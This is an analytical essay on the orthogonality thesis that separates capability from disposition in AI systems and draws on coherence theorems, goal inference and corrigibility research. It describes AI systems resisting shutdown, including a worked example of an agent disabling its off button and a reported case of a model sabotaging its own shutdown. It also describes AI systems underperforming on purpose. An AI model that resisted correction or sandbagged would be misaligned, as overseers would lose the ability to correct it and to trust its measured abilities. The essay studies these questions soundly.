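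$U_\pi$ scores whole histories because scoring each action separately could reward departing from $\pi$. Suppose $\pi$ switches the system off at step 2 of a possible 100. If each correct action earned a point, following $\pi$ would earn 2. Refusing to switch off would lose one point, but the system could then earn 98 more by doing what $\pi$ prescribes for the remaining steps. Under $U_\pi$, a single wrong action loses the whole score, so refusing is never worthwhile.

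The construction fits language models less well, because they choose their words partly at random. An agent that maximises expected utility can randomise only between options that tie for the highest expected utility. If hiding mistakes 40 per cent of the time is optimal under some utility function, that function must score hiding and admitting equally, so hiding them 90 per cent of the time is also optimal, and the strength of the disposition can't be recovered from the function. The policy can be made deterministic again by counting the random number generator's output among the system's observations.

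If functions like $U_\pi$ count as final goals, every system has one, so none falls outside Bostrom's thesis for lack of a goal. Any capable system with odd dispositions also has an odd goal, the $U_\pi$ of the policy it runs, and the two versions of the thesis coincide. But a goal of this kind already specifies everything the system does, including its mistakes. A chess program that blunders away its queen would have been aiming to do so, and its intelligence would explain nothing about its play that the goal didn't already explain.

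### A system that chooses in a circle

Suppose a system picks A when the offer is A or B, B when the offer is B or C, and C when the offer is C or A. For a utility function over the three items to make every one of these choices strictly best, it would need

$$u(A)>u(B)>u(C)>u(A)$$

and no number is greater than itself. A function that gives all three items the same value does permit the choices, but it permits the opposite choices just as well.

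The contradiction disappears if the utility function scores each choice together with the offer. Suppose it gives 1 to "A, when the alternative was B", "B, when the alternative was C" and "C, when the alternative was A", and 0 to the other three possibilities. Each of the system's choices is then strictly best. This works because taking A instead of B and taking A instead of C now count as different outcomes, with different scores.

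This description is sometimes right, though it can look contrived. If A is rock, B is scissors and C is paper, the system always picks the item that beats the other one. Someone who saw only the choices and didn't know the game could not tell whether the system had a sensible aim or muddled preferences.

The usual complaint about circular preferences is that they waste resources. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland will spend a lot of money on taxis. If the circular chooser will pay a cent for each swap, a trader can lead it from C to B to A and back to C, and keep three cents. The chooser has plainly lost if only its item and its money matter, but each swap was still its best choice according to the function over choice histories.

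### Restricting what counts as a goal

The dispositional version is therefore wider than the utility-function version only if some utility functions don't count as goals. One natural limit is that goals must be about outcomes, such as how many paperclips exist at the end, and not about how the system behaved along the way.

John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, show that this limit excludes some policies. They consider a deterministic environment in which only the state of the world at a final time has value. Their example is a policy that always stays in its current state, although it could move from any state to any other. For staying to be optimal, the current state must be at least as good as all the alternatives. Since the policy stays wherever it starts, this must be true of every state, so the only goal about final states that fits the policy is one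 that values them all equally.

If a policy sometimes picks final state X over Y and sometimes Y over X when it could reach both, any utility function it maximizes must assign X and Y the same utility. If such ties link all the final states, the function must assign them all the same utility.

A program that leaves every document as it finds it has roughly this policy, and many people would want that disposition in an assistant with access to their files. The dispositional version of the thesis covers it, but a utility version limited to final outcomes does not. This difference depends heavily on the restriction to final outcomes. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if earlier steps can also carry rewards, every policy is optimal for some choice of rewards. They also say their proof fails once the agent is uncertain which state it is in, as any real system would be.

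Another natural limit is to allow only simple utility functions. A program can compute $U_\pi$ by running $\pi$ and checking each action against it, so $U_\pi$ is about as complicated as $\pi$. This limit therefore excludes $U_\pi$ for a chess program, but not for the twitching robot, whose policy is short. A better test is whether the utility function is much simpler than the policy it explains. "Win at chess" passes if running time counts towards complexity, because a short program could in theory play perfectly by searching every continuation, but the search would take impossibly long. Goal reductionism, which treats goals as compact summaries of behaviour, needs some restriction like this.

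### Reading a goal back off behaviour

Inferring the goal behind a policy is hard, even with a sensible list of candidate goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split an agent into a reward function $R$, which represents the agent's goal, and a planner $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$.

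Far too many pairs of planner and reward function fit a given policy. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the same policy. At the other extreme, the reward function can encode the whole policy by giving 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to the rest. A greedy planner, which takes the action with the largest immediate reward, will then reproduce the policy exactly.

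A less artificial case is the reversal of both parts at once. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with any reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

A grandmaster's moves could come from a superb planner who wants to win, or from a terrible planner who wants to lose and always chooses the move that serves this aim worst. Watching more games wouldn't show which description is right, because both predict the same move in every position. Armstrong and Mindermann even assume that the observer already knows the whole policy.

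Choosing the simplest explanation does little to distinguish what an agent wants from the exact opposite, and if anything it favours the silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Every pair that fits $\pi$ contains enough information to compute $\pi$, so none can be much simpler than $\pi$. The silly pairs, in which the planner ignores its input or the reward function copies the policy, need only a few lines of code on top of $\pi$, so they are close to the minimum. Reversing $p$ and $R$ adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

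These results depend on using a reasonable programming language. One could design a language in which the right pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an enormously long code, and there is no settled account of what makes a language reasonable. The further claim that the right pair is more complex than the silly ones is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A correct account of what those people wanted would have to include how large the bias was, why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a great many similar details. People from different cultures also disagree about which choices are irrational.

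Suppose a machine tries to help someone by maximising a reward function inferred from their behaviour. Whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the behaviour equally well would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

People can work out what others want, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what agents tend to want and how rational they tend to be that do not come from observation alone. When a program minimises a loss, for example, engineers routinely assume that it is competent and conclude that its goal is a low loss, rather than a high loss that it is very bad at achieving.

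This affects how anyone could test the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom's two axes correspond roughly to the planner and the reward function, and behaviour shows only what the two produce together. A trading system that steadily loses money could be an incompetent system that aims to make money or a competent one that aims to lose it, and these are very different points on Bostrom's axes. The dispositional version avoids this problem for one axis, because an observer can check a claim such as "it loses money in most market conditions" without splitting the policy into skill and aim. Its other axis, capability, is harder to observe.

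### Do capable agents have to maximise utility?

If high capability forced a system to have consistent preferences over outcomes, the difference between the two versions would disappear for the most capable systems, where it matters most. Many writers on AI risk have thought something like this is true. They argue that an agent that cannot be represented as maximising expected utility will sometimes follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. A very capable agent would not do that, they say, so it must be representable as maximising expected utility. The supposed results behind the first step are called coherence theorems.

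In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorem exists and goes through the results that people cite. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, states that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it doesn't involve dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem involves dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are transitive and complete.

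Thornley mainly disputes completeness, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. He thinks an agent could instead have a *preferential gap*. For example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, they would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But they may well still have no preference, in which case they have a preferential gap.

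Such a person could be exploited without ever going against a preference. They could start with the egg and a dollar, swap both for the album, and then swap the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Thornley replies that nothing forces them to make the last swap. They can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. If they can see the trades coming and reason backwards from the end, and if their strict preferences are transitive, this rule protects them from all exploitation of this kind and never makes them act against a preference.

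Shah answered in the comments with a small theorem. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for moving from any possible world to any other, and no round trip can lose it money. Then if it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it must demand payment to move from 3 back to 1. This rules out an agent that goes in circles, paying a cent for every swap. Thornley accepts the theorem but says that it excludes only cycles, which falls far short of showing that the agent maximises expected utility. As Shah acknowledges, the theorem also assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. The two largely agree on the substance. Shah himself thinks that coherence theorems alone cannot establish that AI is dangerous, and that one also has to argue that the AI will have goals.

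Wentworth and Lorell disagree with Thornley about whether incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. Wentworth had once described an agent that never trades between anchovy and mushroom pizza, whichever it has, and he had seen nothing wrong with it. *Why Not Subagents?* retracts this and claims that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies. To see how they could, suppose the agent in the egg and album example has only the egg, and can get the egg and a dollar by first accepting the album. If it refuses any trade it doesn't positively prefer, it will refuse the album and miss the dollar. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley agrees that this short-sighted rule leads to dominated strategies, but says that agents with incomplete preferences can follow other rules. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports him with formal results. Wentworth replies that small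 examples leave out most of the trades an agent would meet in a larger world.

Thornley's argument about what the theorems prove seems stronger. The question also matters in practice because his proposal for building a capable agent that lets people switch it off relies on preferential gaps. If high capability required complete preferences, an agent built this way could not be highly capable.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is pressure towards goals even without a proof. Training is a more concrete source of pressure. If developers grade a system on later outcomes, it will score lower for running in circles, and training will tend to remove the habit. A utility function over whole histories could in theory make the circles worthwhile, but a system with that function would do badly in training. This is a good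 reason to expect many capable systems to act as if they rank outcomes. But it depends on how people train them, so it supports a tendency claim and does not show that a capable system without such a ranking is impossible.

### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

If every policy maximises something, a useful measure of goal-directedness has to come in degrees and has to exclude functions like $U_\pi$. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) compares two ways of generating policies. One picks a policy uniformly at random. The other picks a reward function at random and then a policy that is nearly optimal for it. The goal-directedness of a policy $\pi_0$ is the ratio

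$$G(\pi_0)=\frac{P(\pi_0\mid \text{random reward, near-optimal policy})}{P(\pi_0\mid \text{random policy})}$$

Suppose a system in one of three rooms can stay where it is or move to either of the others. If its choice depends only on its current room, it has $3^3=27$ possible policies. For simplicity, assume that rewards attach to rooms and that each reward function leads to an exactly optimal policy. A random reward then makes one room the best, and the optimal policy is to go there from anywhere and stay. "Always go to room 1" has probability 1/3 under random rewards and 1/27 under random policies, so its score is 9. "Always stay put" scores 0, in line with Wentworth and Lorell's theorem. But if rewards can attach to moves as well as rooms, some reward functions favour staying put, and its score rises above 0. The researcher has to choose what rewards can attach to, and can't determine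 the right choice from the policy alone.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness, a measure of roughly how much better one can predict a policy by assuming that it pursues a given utility function. A footnote acknowledges that any such measure must avoid the trivial result that every policy maximises a function tailored to it. This one does so by letting researchers exclude the system's own actions from what the utility function can score. That rules out $U_\pi$, but a system that cares about its own conduct, for example about never telling a lie, may then not count as goal-directed. The authors have so far tried the measure only in small-scale experiments, and they hope to apply it to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input, which would add evidence beyond behaviour.

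*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a language model uses its abilities on a task it has been given. A score of 0 means the model does no better than random actions, and 1 means it does as well as its abilities allow. Suppose the task is to build a tall tower of blocks. If random actions would produce a tower of 10 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would produce one of 50, and the model builds one of 40, it scores 0.75, because it has covered 30 of the 40 centimetres between random and full effort. A model that is bad at measuring blocks can still score 1 if it does its best. A negative score means the model did worse than random, as a model that was trying to fail might.

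Because the researcher supplies the goal, this method does not show what goals the model itself has. A model with quite different goals could score 1 by following instructions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tries to make such tests more demanding by changing the environment and adding tasks with several goals, then checking whether the behaviour still fits the goal. The tower score also depends on separate estimates of the model's abilities. If those estimates are too low, the score can rise above 1, and if they are too high, a model that is using its full abilities will look less goal-directed than it is.

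## Whether capability can be measured apart from disposition

Abilities and dispositions overlap, which is a serious problem for the dispositional version of the thesis. To say that a program can beat grandmasters at chess seems to mean that it is disposed to beat them when it tries. If so, the claim that any capability can go with any disposition profile may contradict itself.

The plainest case is a system that never answers and so scores zero on every test. It may have no capabilities, in which case a disposition never to answer is incompatible with any capability level above zero. It may instead have capabilities that it never shows, but then someone has to explain what makes that true.

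Under some current definitions, a model cannot have hidden capabilities. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a model's capability as its "consistent behavioral pattern" over groups of similar test items. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability if its probability of solving the task exceeds a fixed threshold. By either definition, a model that refuses every chemistry question has no capability in chemistry, however much chemistry it learned before its developers trained it to refuse.

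### A chess program that loses to children

Imagine a chess program of master strength that loses on purpose to children. It searches for the best move in every position, but against children it plays a bad one. If nine in ten of its opponents are children and it beats all the adults, it wins only 10 per cent of its games. Nobody who knew the details would call it a weak player. Its *performance*, what it does on a given occasion, is usually poor, but its *competence*, the ability behind the performance, is the same in every game.

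This case is fairly easy because the program sometimes wins. Its profile includes both losing to children and beating adults, and the games against adults reveal its competence. If the program instead lost to everyone, its games might still show signs of skill, because it is hard to lose reliably to a five-year-old who gives away every piece. A program that always manages it must be looking several moves ahead. But if the program resigns on the first move, its games contain no evidence of competence.

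### What "trying" means without goals

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) is the most detailed attempt to separate capability from disposition in AI models. It adapts an old philosophical analysis of human abilities. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. More exactly, a model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which, reliably across a range of test questions, its output succeeds at X if the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at X. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method of picking words from the model's probabilities, and any filters.

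"Trying" in this sense doesn't require a will, an intention or a final goal. Harding and Sharadin take no position on whether models are agents, and they propose a behavioural test. An output is directed at a task if it changes when the input is altered in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when the input is altered in a way that doesn't. Suppose a user asks a model for 23 plus 34 and it answers 57. If the model is adding, its answer should change when the user replaces 23 with 24, but not when the user replaces "plus" with a plus sign. If the user had first told the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would be right only by coincidence. The test would detect this because the answer would still be 57 after the user replaced 23 with 24.

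A system without final goals can therefore try to do things. A language model might try to add two numbers in one sentence and find a rhyme in the next, with no lasting aim behind either. This matters because the dispositional version of the thesis would gain little by dropping final goals from one axis if the capability axis still depended on them.

Harding and Sharadin would have testers measure a capability by discarding every output that isn't an attempt at the task and seeing how often the rest succeed. For the chess program, this should mean discarding the games against children. The behavioural test alone can't identify those games, because a program that picks the worst move also changes its move when the position changes and ignores irrelevant details such as the colour of the board. Testers would have to decide whether "trying to lose" explains the moves better than "trying to win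 and playing badly", the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour may not settle such questions and that testers may have to look inside the model. In the chess program, testers could look for a good move that the search found and the program then rejected.

If a system never succeeds at a task by accident, its success rate is the product of two factors:

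$$P(\text{success})=P(\text{tries})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{tries})$$

How often a model attempts a task is a disposition, and how often its attempts succeed is a capability. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain what happens when developers train a model on human feedback, which makes the kinds of output that people prefer more likely. Suppose a model attempts 90 per cent of requests for hate speech and 80 per cent of its attempts succeed, so it fulfils 72 per cent of the requests. If training cuts the attempts to 1 per cent, it fulfils only 0.8 per cent of the requests, though it is as good at hate speech as before. Harding and Sharadin think this is roughly what happens, because clever prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. Asking a model to reason step by step, by contrast, can make an attempt more likely to succeed without making the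 model more likely to try.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a statistical way to separate capability from disposition. It treats a capability as a hidden property that is *monotonic*, meaning that more of it never makes success less likely. A propensity, or disposition, has an ideal band for each task. For example, a chess player may draw winning games by being too cautious or lose them by being too reckless. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) offers test items for this approach. Researchers use prompts to push a model along a scale from −3 to +3 and estimate its propensity from which responses fall inside the ideal band. This should work for a model whose answers vary with the prompt, but a system that never answers provides no data to fit.

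### The system that never tries

If a system never tries, the first factor in the equation is zero and the second is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. Harding and Sharadin discuss a hypothetical model whose training worked so well that no prompt could make it attempt hate speech. They say that, intuitively, the training has removed the model's ability to produce it. Yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, though they are unsure whether that statement has a definite truth value. Philosophers have long raised similar cases against the conditional analysis of human abilities.

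The conditional also can't just mean that the system never tries and fails. A brick meets that condition for chess because it never tries to play, but it can't play chess.

Harding and Sharadin mention an amendment that would avoid this. Under it, a model can do X only if some action is practically available to it and trying to perform that action would typically lead it to do X. They suggest that an action is available to a language model to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that counts as performing it. The model that never attempts hate speech would then lack the ability to produce it, which matches intuition. But the amendment makes capability depend on disposition again, because an action that a model is disposed never to take is unavailable to it. On the amended analysis, a model cannot be both highly capable and disposed never to answer.

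### Scoring capability on performance

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that puts unused ability aside altogether. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". If an agent had intelligence but no desire to use it, they say, the intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. Their measure is

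$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its intelligence score. Each $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward after any history. $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward can't exceed 1, and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the policy's expected total reward in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit, so simple environments count most. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score because it could only play chess.

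A simplified case with three environments shows how this measure ties capability to disposition. Let games against adults have weight 0.5, chess puzzles 0.25 and games against children 0.25, and let the value in each run from 0 to 1. A program that is perfect in the first two and has value $v$ against children scores

$$0.5\times 1+0.25\times 1+0.25\times v=0.75+0.25v$$

The program scores at least 0.75 whatever it does against children, so if the required score is 0.75, it can lose to them every time. If the required score is 0.9, $v$ must be at least 0.6, so the program can't have the disposition to lose to every child. If the required score is 1, it has to beat them all.

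More generally, when the weights add up to 1, a required score $T$ forces a value of at least $1-(1-T)/w$ in an environment with weight $w$. So if we measure capability by performance, rising capability narrows the range of possible dispositions, starting with those that affect the environments with the most weight. A habit of failing in an environment with weight 0.01 remains possible until the required score passes 0.99. Dispositions that don't affect reward, such as rudeness in a chess program scored only on its play, remain possible even at a perfect score.

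The full measure also favours policies that follow the reward. $E$ includes environments that reward beating children and environments that reward losing to them, and a high-scoring policy has to adapt to both. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) extends the measure to negative rewards and shows that, for suitable choices of the underlying computer, a policy that ignores reward scores exactly 0. A policy that is good at collecting punishments gets a negative score. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) examines measures with this symmetry, under which swapping an agent's responses to rewards and punishments reverses the sign of its score. An expert at losing therefore ranks below a program that moves at random, though losing consistently may take as much skill as winning. Ignoring the sign would credit the expert loser's skill, but a skilled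 system that didn't respond to reward would still score 0.

The weights are also less objective than the formula suggests. The length of the shortest program depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs it. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change how agents rank, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the ranking can change completely if any reference machine is allowed. For any computable policy, even one that does nothing, a machine can be chosen that gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI gets the highest possible score on its own reference machine, but another machine can give it a score close to 0 while other policies score close to 1.

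The trick is to put nearly all the weight on an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the favoured policy and never rewards it again once it deviates. Changing the weights in the chess example to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 has a similar effect. The score of the program that loses only to children falls from 0.75 to 0.2, while the score of a program that beats children and fails at everything else rises from 0.25 to 0.8.

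Leike and Hutter consider the machines in their proofs unnatural, but they also report that nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses, to justify their weights. Without agreed weights, there is no agreed list of dispositions that conflict with a high score. A defender of the orthogonality thesis could even choose a machine on which silence scores close to the maximum, though this choice would convince nobody.

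### Measuring capability at its best

One repair is to measure capability and disposition under different conditions. Let $S(x,b)$ be how well system $x$ performs after treatment $b$, such as a particular prompt or a period of extra training, and let $B$ be the set of treatments that testers may use. Then define capability as the best result they can get:

$$K_B(x)=\max_{b\in B}S(x,b)$$

The chess program counts as a master even if it loses to every child it meets, because it will play at full strength if a prompt tells it that its opponent is an adult. Harding and Sharadin similarly recommend comparing models under the conditions in which each does best, even if this means using different prompts for each, provided that the model is really attempting the task.

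If $B$ contains only prompts, the system that never answers still has no capability. If $B$ includes training, the system might be highly capable, because an hour of training might be enough to make it play like a master. Harding and Sharadin regard the retrained system as a new model, but they accept its success as indirect evidence of the original's capability if the training needed very little computing power. The original can then have a high capability and a disposition never to answer, but capability no longer depends on the policy alone. A silent chess master and a brick have the same policy, which is to do nothing, and the chess master is easy to retrain only because of its internal structure.

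The amount of training also has to be limited. Otherwise, a large untrained network would count as a chess master because training could turn it into one. "Capability" would then mean little more than the capacity to learn, and the thesis would be true almost by definition, since further training could remove any disposition that got in the way.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* estimates a model's capability at a task by separately testing the skills the task requires. It finds that most models fail to make full use of their abilities in some tasks, especially when they have to gather information. This is some evidence that real models can perform below their capability. But the method assumes that a model does its best on the skill tests, and a chess program that loses games on purpose might also fail chess puzzles on purpose.

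### Restricting the dispositions

The other repair is to limit the thesis to dispositions that leave competence intact. Armstrong similarly restricts the utility-function version by excluding goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

This repair makes the thesis true by definition if the permitted dispositions are simply those compatible with a given level of capability, because the thesis then means only that every compatible combination is possible. The restriction therefore has to describe the excluded profiles without mentioning compatibility. Excluding two kinds of profile seems to be enough to remove the contradiction. The first kind specifies how well a system does when it tries, such as "plays badly even when it is trying to win". Under the second kind, such as never answering, no prompt would make the system try the tasks that measure its capability.

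Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the set of profiles that remain, and let $B$ contain prompts but no further training. A reconstruction of the repaired thesis is that, for almost every capability level $\ell$ and almost every profile $d$ in $\mathcal{D}$,

$$\exists x\,\big[K_B(x)=\ell\;\wedge\;D(x)=d\big]$$

Many cases of the thesis are easy to prove, though it is not true by definition. For a disposition with a limited trigger, such as losing to children, a programmer can take a capible system and add a rule that overrides its normal behaviour whenever the trigger appears. The system still shows its full ability under other prompts. The thesis would be much easier to prove if testers were allowed a little further training, because the programmer could then add a rule that applied under every prompt and the testers could train it away.

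With prompts alone, this method doesn't work for dispositions that hold in all conditions. For example, a system might never gather information before it acts, whatever anyone asks of it. This profile belongs to $\mathcal{D}$ because it doesn't specify how well the system does and lets it attempt any task, but it might still prevent the system from being good at very much.

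## Which dispositions high capability might rule out

A disposition can make a task impossible, make it take more resources, or leave performance intact but prevent the agent from staying in operation. For example, a courier who never leaves the house cannot deliver a parcel. One who refuses to use motorways can deliver it, but needs more time and fuel. One who never charges anybody may be as fast as any rival, but will go out of business.

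A capability level $\ell$ and a disposition profile $d$ might contradict each other, in which case no possible system has both. A system with both might be possible but much harder to build than one with $\ell$ alone. Or such systems might be easy to build but keep losing to competitors until none are left. Only a contradiction would be a counterexample to the repaired thesis, which is a claim about what is possible. Extra difficulty counts against the claim that training can easily install any profile, and competition affects which profiles people should expect in the systems that survive.

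### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of very capable AI, makes the argument that comes closest to showing a contradiction. Some people had said that language models turned out not to want much, and asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking agents would change their minds. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, Soares (2023) replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, and that not wanting much and being bad at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

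1. A long task means bringing a large and only partly observed world into a particular state that is hard to reach.
2. Surprises will upset any plan for doing this, and a system that drifts to a new target after each surprise won't reliably reach the one it started with.
3. A system that reliably succeeds must therefore keep finding new ways back to the same target.
4. If a system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles, it "wants" that outcome in a behavioural sense.
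5. So a system that reliably succeeds at long tasks wants things in this sense.

The fourth step is a definition that makes no claim about feelings or internal states. In an example Soares borrows from Yudkowsky, nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in. The definition is close to Armstrong's test for having a goal, with obstacles added. Systems can meet it to different degrees, and a chess program that wins however its opponent moves already meets it to some extent.

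Soares's argument does seem to rule out a highly capable system that gives up or changes target at every obstacle, whatever the prompt, because such a system could not complete long tasks in an unpredictable world. The repaired thesis permits this profile, so it is an exception to the thesis, but a narrow one that concerns persistence and leaves the target open. Soares thinks that a system trained to achieve X will probably end up pursuing something else that went along with X in training. Similarly, early humans wanted good meals and admiring friends, and those wants led them to have many descendants. Later humans still had those wants, but they invented birth control and could satisfy them without having many descendants.

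Soares adds that a system which is good at getting round obstacles will treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied that this conclusion needs more than the behavioural sense of wanting. Suppose a system is very good at answering the question "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" Christiano says the important test is to ask it the same question about Y. If it wants X in the sense that matters for AI risk, its answers will still serve X. But it may simply be good at working out which actions lead to which results, as a navigation app finds a way round closed roads to whatever address someone types in.

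A participant in the discussion quoted an earlier comment in which Soares had answered this kind of objection. He argued that the world is too unpredictable for any system to write out a full plan in advance. If a research project involves 20 experiments in a row, each with two possible results, a complete plan needs over a million branches. Even a chess program can't list all its moves before the game starts. A useful adviser must therefore either recommend a plan that includes running a reasoner as events unfold, or take in new observations and recommend one action at a time. Either way, some system keeps steering throughout the project, and people need to make that system safe.

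Other commenters reply that one can ask Christiano's question again after every surprise. The whole loop of questions, answers and actions then steers towards X, while the part that answers the questions only needs to produce good answers. One commenter describes an AI that works towards a six-month objective while a human reviews each hour of its actions and rates how useful they look. Such an AI seems more likely to end up aiming at actions the reviewer will like than at the six-month result. The commenter admits that it might perform worse than an AI trained on final results, but adds that corporations achieve long-run goals in much the same way. An opponent objects that a corporation works because employees want to satisfy their bosses, who want to satisfy theirs. This is true, but all of those wants can be short-term.

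This is partly a disagreement about which system wants X, as with the chat service and its filter. The loop wants X in the behavioural sense, even if the model inside it does not.

Language models now complete far longer tasks than they could in 2023. An agent that works for hours on a piece of software has to notice when its tests fail and try something else, so by Soares's definition it wants to finish the software, at least while working on it. This fits his prediction, but his definition nearly guarantees that result. Christiano had already accepted in 2023 that language model agents adjust to obstacles. He objected to the move from this weak sense of wanting to a stronger one, in which people cannot control or test what the system wants. If a new prompt gives the agent a new target, it has become good at long tasks without acquiring a lasting target of its own. Success at longer tasks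 can't show whether this is the case, so one would have to change the prompt and check whether the agent still pursued any of the old target.

Christiano does expect more capable systems to want things in the stronger sense, but for a different reason. He thinks a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of situations is likely to want reward itself or something that reliably goes with it. This is a claim about what training tends to produce, and it isn't specific to long tasks.

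### Accepting correction

Corrigibility is probably the most important disputed disposition. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences. Researchers at MIRI have long held that this disposition does not come naturally to capable agents. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a smart AI would, by default, stop its developers from changing its goals if it could. Another passage from the supplement, reproduced in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, is headed "'Intelligent' (Usually) Implies 'Incorrigible'".

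Suppose an agent values finishing its work at 10 and being switched off first at 0, and there is an even chance that someone will press the off button. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected value is 5. If it can disable the button at a loss of 1, its expected value rises to 9, so it will disable the button.

Its designers could try to fix this by also giving it 10 for shutting down when someone presses the button, so that it would gain nothing by disabling the button. If they set the figure too high, at 12, the agent would have a reason to get the button pressed. At exactly 10, the agent would not care whether the button worked, so it would make no effort to repair the button or to build a similar one into any program it wrote to help with the job. Soares and colleagues analyse utility functions meant to avoid all of these problems.

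The difficulty applies to an agent that maximises a utility function over outcomes, but the dispositional version doesn't assume that a capable system is such an agent. A programmer could add a rule that stops any capable system as soon as its operator types a certain word, but this wouldn't make the system corrigible, because it might lock the operator out first. Every plan a corrigible system makes has to avoid locking the operator out, so corrigibility can't be confined to a single trigger.

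Still, it is hard to find a contradiction between corrigibility and capability. Suppose a builder finishes extensions despite late deliveries and bad weather, but stops work when a client cancels. Stopping doesn't make the builder any worse at building. The goal was to build the extension for as long as the client wanted it, so the cancellation isn't an obstacle to that goal. Soares's argument about long tasks doesn't rule out goals with a condition like this. Some researchers would go further and make corrigibility a system's only goal, so that it has no other goal to protect from correction.

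The words "by default" and "usually" in the MIRI supplement also allow for a capable system that accepts correction. The dispute is then about how hard it is to train a system to accept correction, and whether it would still do so in situations unlike those in training. A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that an apparent case of a model sabotaging its own shutdown looked, on closer investigation, like confusion about the task.

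### The cost of a replaceable goal

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge compares two kinds of system. One has three separate parts: a world model that predicts the consequences of actions, a reward function that ranks those consequences, and a planner that looks for the action with the best predicted result. Engineers can replace the reward function without changing the other two parts. The other kind is a learned policy that maps observations more or less directly to actions. Its skill and objective are entangled, because a policy trained on one reward function may perform very badly on another.

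In a town with 100 road junctions, a driver with a map can go anywhere but has to work out a route each time. Another driver has a list that gives the right turn at every junction for reaching the station. This driver can get there without a map or any planning, but the list doesn't help with getting to the hospital. Covering every junction as a destination would take 100 such lists, with about 10,000 entries in total.

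Developers often choose something like the list because planning at every step takes a great deal of computation. If they need a system for only one task or a few similar ones, doing the work once, during training, takes less computation. As Belrose and Pope also argued, a specialised system can leave out information that its present goal doesn't require, though Millidge adds that the system cannot recover it later. Millidge sees complete separation of goals from intelligence as one end of a trade-off, with humans and deep learning systems somewhere in the middle.

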